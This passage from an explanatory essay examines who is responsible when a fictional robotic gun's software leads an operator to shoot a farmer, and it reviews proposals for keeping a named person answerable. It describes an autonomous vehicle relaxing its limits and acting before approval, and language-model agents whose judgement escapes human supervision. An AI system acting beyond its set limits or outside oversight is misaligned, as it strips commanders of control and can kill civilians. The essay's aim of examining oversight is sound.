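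The battalion commander had this kind of control. If he had limited the gun to shooting at drones, the farmer would have lived, and so would other farmers in similar situations.

This position gives commanders a reason to ask hard questions about a gun before they accept it, because they know they will have to answer for its mistakes. It also fits how we treat other dangerous things. Someone who releases a fierce dog in a park is still to blame if it bites someone, even though the dog chose whom to bite.

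Responsibility depends on knowledge as well as control. A dog's owner usually knows that it bites, but the battalion commander received a gun that his own army had tested and approved, and nobody told him that the tests had left out civilians. The Cove describes commanders who must answer for recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit".

It is fair to expect the commander to explain his decision to the family, since he sent the gun to their village. Whether he deserves blame depends on what he could have found out. If he asked for the error rate and received a false answer, most of the blame should fall on whoever gave it, but he deserves a larger share if he never asked.

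### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish took the term "moral crumple zone", which came up in the Patriot case, from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator in a highly automated system may absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the system. Its examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447, in which attention fell on the errors of operators or pilots who had been working with confusing automated systems.

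The gun's operator is in this position. He was the last person to act, and the log shows his name next to the time he pressed the button. An inquiry could easily find "operator error", the army could retrain him, and everyone else could leave the three-second limit and the rule about marks unchanged. Criminal law would probably protect him from prison, but not from a reprimand or newspaper headlines.

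Elish's idea is a warning about where blame tends to fall. It does not prove an operator innocent, and an operator who had a minute and a clear picture could misuse it as an excuse. Even with three seconds, this operator could have let the request expire. How much that counts against him depends on his training. If his instructors taught him that an expired request is a safe result, he should have let it expire. If they marked him down whenever a request expired, much of the blame for his habit belongs to them.

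### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose that control over such a system requires two conditions. "Tracking" means that the whole system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and use it. "Tracing" means that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

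Both conditions fail in the incident. The squad was under "weapons tight", so the fact that nobody had identified the man was a decisive reason not to shoot him, but the ranking program did not respond to that reason. Tracing fails because nobody understood enough of the system. The manufacturer knew how the program treated marks, and the sergeants knew that they marked people for other reasons, but no one person knew both.

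On this view, nobody had meaningful control, even though a person pressed the button. Pressing a button is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of control. The theory also explains why responsibility should be shared, since the programme office, the commander and the manufacturer were each supposed to help make sure that somebody understood the gun before it reached the village.

A critic could object that the theory is more useful before a death than after it. If tracing fails, an investigator will find nobody who understood the system, which sounds like the responsibility gap again. The best reply is that fielding the gun without such a person was itself a failure, and an investigator can ask who decided to do it.

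The theory also does not specify whose reasons the system should respond to. If a commander wanted to kill every man in the village, a gun that reliably did so would be responding to his reasons. It would be under his control, but he would still be a war criminal. Meaningful control makes it easier to identify who is to blame for a killing, but it does not justify the killing.

In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement at the Geneva talks, according to The Cove. But a government could support the phrase and still consider it enough for the operator to press a button, so the statement helps the farmer only if governments adopt something like the two conditions.

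### When the judgement moves upstream

More recently, Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that the important judgements are moving away from the person who approves the shot. The paper examines agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Armies may use these agents for data fusion, combining reports from many sensors and people into a single picture.

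Older fusion software follows rules or training that people set in advance. An agent can interpret a commander's plain-language order, divide it into smaller goals, send a drone for more information and decide when to consult a human. It can also store information about earlier events. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent has a record that tree shade changed the colour of a certain type of enemy vehicle the last time it encountered one, so it may accept a lower level of confidence this time.

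Davidovic argues that human judgement in a decision to kill must at least be part of an ordinary explanation of why the killing happened. Data fusion often explains why a weapon struck one target and not another. If a software agent did the fusion, human judgement is missing from the most important part of the explanation, even if a person gave the final approval.

She compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out the evidence of his alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the officer's omission caused the mistake. She thinks such final approval can be little more than "window-dressing", and that relying on it may distract people from better safeguards.

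Davidovic argues that the judgement of the people who built and tested the agent is not enough, because the agent reinterprets their aims so often that those aims no longer explain what it does. She also thinks that people could not supervise it as it works, because only another AI system could keep up.

The comparison with the prosecutor fits the farmer's death well. The program counted a request to watch him as evidence that he was an enemy, and the screen hid how uncertain the software's assessment was. These facts explain the shooting better than the fact that the operator pressed the button.

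The comparison is less convincing as a case against all software of this kind. The police officer can be questioned and blamed, but the rule about marks also has a human author, somewhere at the manufacturer, and an investigator could find the line of code and ask who wrote it. People still exercise judgement with this software, but they do so earlier, when they write the rule.

If a language-model agent ran the squad's network, there might be no such author. The agent could link the sergeant's mark to a man who had a rocket launcher beside another shed the day before, and infer by itself that the mark meant an enemy. The next morning, it might interpret the same mark differently. Nobody would have decided that marks count as evidence, so the responsibility gap would be much harder to close.

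Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. Davidovic herself allows that human involvement can reduce the risks of recognition software on some weapons. She also says there is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs Lattice, the Anduril battle-management platform she uses as an example. None of the squad systems described so far appears to rely on such an agent either. Her argument is therefore more a reason to keep these agents away from a squad's target list than to excuse the people behind today's software.

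### The same shot without machines

Suppose the squad had no linked sights, ranking program or robot. The sergeant shouts, "Man by the shed, carrying something long, watch him!" A rifleman at the far end of the wall hears only "man by the shed", sees what he takes for a rocket launcher, and shoots the farmer.

The legal result is almost the same. The rifleman made an honest mistake, so he probably committed no war crime, and his commander then has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The government is still immune from a lawsuit over combat. Liability fails at these points whether or not a machine is involved, because lawmakers chose to limit war crimes to acts committed with a guilty mind and to keep most battlefield mistakes out of court.

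Human squads are also not always honest about what happened. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person. If the rifleman's friends all say that the farmer raised a weapon, an investigator may never learn the truth. A log from the robotic gun could show the mark, the 22 per cent, the label and the three seconds, if the army keeps it and lets the investigator see it. In that respect, the machine could make it easier to hold people responsible.

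The human case is still simpler to investigate when the witnesses are honest. The sergeant voiced his doubt, and the soldiers who heard him can repeat what he said. The rifleman can say what he saw and why he fired. Everyone who made an important decision that morning was at the wall, and none of them needs to explain how software works.

The software's mistake can also spread further than the rifleman's. Other squads will not fire because he misheard one shout, but the rule about marks applies in every squad that has the same software, and it can cause the same death in any of them until somebody changes it. An army can measure in advance how often this software leads operators to approve shots at farmers, even though it can't predict which rifleman will mishear a shout. If the programme office fields the gun without measuring this, its officials cannot fairly say that nobody could have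 known.

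## Proposals for keeping a named person answerable

In the fictional shooting of the farmer, the operator had three seconds to approve the shot, and his screen did not show the software's level of uncertainty. Researchers and campaigners have proposed rules that would give an operator like him more time, make someone accountable for the gun before he receives it, or preserve better evidence. A rule that would have saved the farmer matters more than one that would only have helped the inquiry, although an army that expects a thorough inquiry may also take more care.

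### A legal minimum of five seconds

In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any "autonomous lethal engagement". Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as Congress received notice. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The proposal has no bill text or named sponsor.

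ARI bases the five-second minimum on research into how quickly people understand a situation. It argues that people cannot form even a minimal picture in less than about three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. One of its two sources is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Judging who somebody is, as a gun's operator must, may take longer than noticing where other cars are. ARI also says that the Patriot operator who shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the Patriot crew had about a minute, so a five-second minimum would not have helped them.

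The rule might not have covered the farmer's death. ARI wants human approval to be the norm and fully autonomous fire the exception. The gun already needed a person's approval to fire, so an army lawyer could argue that its shots were not autonomous. To close that gap, Congress would have to apply the minimum to any gun whose software picks out targets for a person to approve.

If the rule did apply, the operator would have had two more seconds with the same cropped picture. By ARI's figures those seconds are useful, and he might have recognised the hoe. But the screen would still not have shown him the 22 per cent or the sergeant's doubt. ARI accepts that time alone is not enough and also calls for training and for displays that show the basis of a recommendation.

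Congress would also have to decide when the clock starts. If four robots send requests together and their clocks run at the same time, the operator has little more than a second for each request.

The main drawback is in defence against drones, where a squad may get only five seconds' warning. ARI's exemption deals with this, but the gun that shot the farmer also had a time limit designed for drones. If Congress exempted the whole system, the army could rely on the exemption when firing at people too. It would be safer to exempt only firing at drones and missiles.

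The waiver requirement may do more for accountability than the five-second rule itself. The army would have needed a commander's waiver to keep its three-second limit, so an investigator could have started with whoever granted it. That benefit would disappear if commanders routinely waived the rule for a whole deployment.

### A card that lists forbidden uses

ARI also wants the Pentagon to certify AI systems before it awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card", a standard document that describes the system's training data and the gaps in it, the conditions in which the system has passed tests, its known failures, and the uses for which it is not certified.

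Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone footage, shows why training data matters. According to ARI, its image recognition software initially relied on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was of little use when Americans tried to monitor refugees in Ukraine. The programme needed new satellite images of Ukraine to retrain the software.

An accurate card for the robotic gun would have listed villages among the places where the gun was not certified for use, because nobody had tested how often operators approve shots at civilians. The farmer would have lived if the battalion commander had followed the card, and the commander could not have ignored it and then claimed that nobody told him about the missing tests.

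Certification would delay purchases, and every software update could make the card outdated. A test before the contract is signed may also cover only the software, but the number of farmers shot depends on how soldiers respond to the software's output.

### Humans as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) compares the operator of a military AI system to the handler of a combat dog. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind, and even a well-trained dog may disobey. Armies still use dogs because a handler who knows a dog well can often sense when it is about to misbehave. Deciding when to take off the muzzle is part of the handler's job, so the handler is responsible if the dog bites the wrong person.

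Wood argues that soldiers should take the same responsibility for AI systems whose workings they cannot inspect. Handlers would join while engineers were still training the system, study its data and mistakes, and try to trick or break it. They would then take it into the field, help technicians after a failure and have some say over retraining. If an officer ordered a strike that the handler thought too dangerous for civilians, the handler would have to stop it.

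The handler would need to know more than whether the system is accurate. Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust. Software may reliably find enemy vehicles but not account for the civilians beside them.

This proposal might well have saved the farmer. An operator who had spent weeks trying to fool the gun would probably have tried marking somebody harmless. He would have seen the label "marked by squad" appear and learned that it was weak evidence that someone was a threat. He could then have let the request at the farm wall expire.

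Wood acknowledges several ways in which the analogy with a dog breaks down:

- One dog's mistake affects one place, while networked machines can repeat the same mistake across many weapons.
- A dog may bite because it is frightened. Software fails for other reasons, such as bad training data or enemy jamming, so the handler has to look for different warning signs.
- Handlers grow attached to dogs, but armies want soldiers to be willing to lose a robot. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve his.

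Familiarity also has limits. If a fault appears, on average, once in 500 requests, a handler who has watched 100 requests has about an 82 per cent chance of never having seen it. An update can also introduce a new fault. The Canadian experiments with identification aids suggest that a handler needs test results as well as familiarity with the machine.

This would require many people. Each handler would need long training with a particular system, but armies want one operator to run several robots and often move soldiers to new jobs.

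The proposal clearly identifies a responsible person, which could be unfair to that person because the manufacturer wrote the rule about marks and left the percentage off the screen. If the army called the operator a handler without letting him train with the gun or refuse to use it, the title would only make him easier to blame.

### Responsibility in the order

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) place responsibility mainly in the commander's orders. They think meaningful human control depends too much on an operator who can watch a machine and intervene. An enemy can jam the operator's link to the machine, and constant supervision makes the machine much slower.

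Their alternative is based on mission command, which many Western armies already use. A commander states the purpose of a mission, its limits and the result he wants, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result. A robot would become one of those subordinates, acting within limits that its testers had certified.

In their fictional example, a wounded soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences keep aircraft away, so the commander puts him on a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one, and a slow one that is well hidden. The commander chooses the partly covered route and sets the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour will add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

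Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 or 3 per cent, which it is allowed to accept by itself. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour adds 7 per cent, so the vehicle requests guidance, but the message does not get through at first, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves, and the vehicle delivers the soldier to the hospital.

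Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. An armed robot that relaxed its limits in the same way could kill someone before the commander knew, and his approval afterwards would be worthless. For weapons, the model would need some limits that a machine may never relax, especially when it has lost contact.

Under this model, the farmer's survival would have depended on the battalion commander's order. If the order had limited the gun to firing at drones, the farmer would have lived. If it had allowed the gun to protect the squad from rockets, the gun might have shot the farmer without the operator being consulted. In either case, investigators could read the order and see what the commander had allowed.

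It would be less clear how the machine interpreted the order, because somebody has to translate the commander's words into terms software can use. A commander might say "only positively identified enemies", but the program might count a sergeant's mark as identification. Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding in this setting.

They nevertheless judge that machines can meet five of the six main principles of mission command, all except mutual trust. In 2020, Bunker gave only a qualified yes for four of those five. Their more favourable verdict relies heavily on the rescue story, in which the vehicle understands its orders because the researchers wrote the story that way.

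The paper is also ambiguous about who answers for a mistake. The commander keeps authority over the mission and its outcome, but the paper also describes the whole military unit as accountable. The farmer's family could learn which battalion killed him without learning who made the decision. Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposed control directives written in advance, modelled on the documents in which patients set out the medical care they would accept. If an army required a commander to sign each directive, an investigator could at least identify who signed it.

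### A record of what the operator saw

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose keeping a continuous archive of what a military AI system did, the sequence of its decisions and what the operator entered. The archive is part of a wider model in which a person must evaluate and approve each target. They accept that this may cause some delay, but argue that people need the time to judge the risk to civilians.

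European developers are working on similar audit logs, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design IV* (2026), part of Gerald Mako's survey of manufacturers. The logs are meant to record sensor inputs, the software's decisions, the operator's commands and the system's state, with cryptographic protection against tampering.

A log with all of this could still miss the main fault in the farmer's case, which was the information that never reached the operator. A useful record would need at least the following:

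| Part of the decision | What the record should contain | What it would show about the farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | The original video and any detections that the software discarded | A man with something long, and anyone near him outside the cropped picture |
| Identified | The label, the software's confidence and the source of each piece of evidence | A 22 per cent estimate, and a sergeant's mark counted as a sign of an enemy |
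| Ranked and assigned | The values, who set them and the next-best plan | The commander's high value for rocket gunners |
| Shown | The operator's screen exactly as he saw it, and for how long | A cropped picture and the label "launcher, marked by squad" |
| Approved | Every approval, refusal and expired request, with times | The moment he pressed the button, and how often he had refused before |
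| Left out | Information that the system held but did not display | The 22 per cent and the wider view |

The record should also identify the software version and who last changed its settings. It would not prove what the operator noticed or believed, so an investigator would still have to interview him. The original video matters because software cannot list a person it never detected.

Records of earlier requests might have prevented the fatal shot, while a record of the shot itself could help only the inquiry. If the programme office had found that operators approved 200 out of 200 requests in training, including some that targeted civilians, it could have changed the time limit before the gun reached the village. Somebody would have needed the job of reading those records and the authority to withdraw the gun.

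Storing the video should not be difficult, since a full day at 5 megabits a second takes up about 54 gigabytes. Sending it over a weak radio link is harder, and a record that stays on the robot may be destroyed or captured with it. Mako also points out that complex logs are a heavy burden for small companies and for drones that cost €499 before tax. That objection is weaker for a gun mount as expensive as Bullfrog.

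Neither Annett and Giordano nor Mako specifies who may read the records. The army would normally hold them, although they may contain evidence of its mistakes. An investigator from outside the chain of command should therefore be able to copy them before anyone can delete them. The operator needs access to defend himself, and the manufacturer needs enough access to find the fault.

The farmer's family would probably not get the full record, because an enemy could use it to learn how to disguise a decoy. The investigator could still tell them what the operator saw, what the screen didn't show and who approved the time limit. Armies would also need to stop superiors from using the records to punish operators who refuse too many requests, since punishing them would encourage operators to approve more.

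### Compliance built in by manufacturers

Between June and September 2026, West Point's Lieber Institute published Mako's five-part survey of how manufacturers build legal duties into weapons. The institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) calls this "compliance by design". The approach includes a legal review before the weapon enters service, technical safeguards such as blocking it from firing in certain areas, and development records that reviewers can check.

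The American examples are combat aircraft. According to public descriptions, software from Anduril and Shield AI proposes actions but does not authorise lethal force. Mako calls this arrangement "human on the loop", although by the usual definition the person is in the loop.

The companies are fairly open about demonstrations. In February 2026, Anduril's Fury aircraft switched between the two companies' programs mid-flight and completed the same mission points with each. Mako reports no figures for how often either program mistakes a civilian for a fighter. Those figures would matter more to a farmer who could be mistaken for one.

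The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) warns that many companies keep their algorithms secret, which limits how thoroughly even the government can examine them. Frequent updates also make it hard to keep records current. In April 2026, control of a Northrop Grumman test aircraft passed among three companies' programs during a three-hour flight. After a mistaken shot by such an aircraft, an investigator would first have to find out whose software was in control.

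The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026) reports that Israeli manufacturers disclose a good deal about the operator's role. Rafael, for example, describes an operator who can supervise up to four of its L-Spike missiles and must authorise each attack. But the paper found no fixed limits in the public material that would prevent an attack on civilians if the operator made a mistake. It also found China's safeguards difficult to assess from outside.

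In Mako's account of Europe, a weapon can abort or hold back automatically when the software's confidence falls below a set threshold. This safeguard would almost certainly have saved the farmer, because any sensible threshold would have been higher than the 22 per cent estimate and the request would not have reached the operator.

Like the "weapons tight" rule, a threshold would also protect some real rocket gunners, and it would not help a farmer whom the software misidentified with high confidence.

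Good design also cannot stop an army from misusing a weapon. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that Lavender and Gospel, two programs linked to Israeli targeting in Gaza, could in principle pass a formal legal review, and that the greater problem was how the military used them. Similarly, a commander could send the robotic gun to a village even if lawyers had approved it for shooting down drones.

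Somebody also has to choose the confidence threshold, and somebody may be able to lower it. An army could require a named official to approve the threshold and every later change, and could lock the setting to prevent unapproved changes. If the official approved 20 per cent, the gun could still have prompted the operator to shoot the farmer, but the family would know which official to ask for the reason behind that figure.
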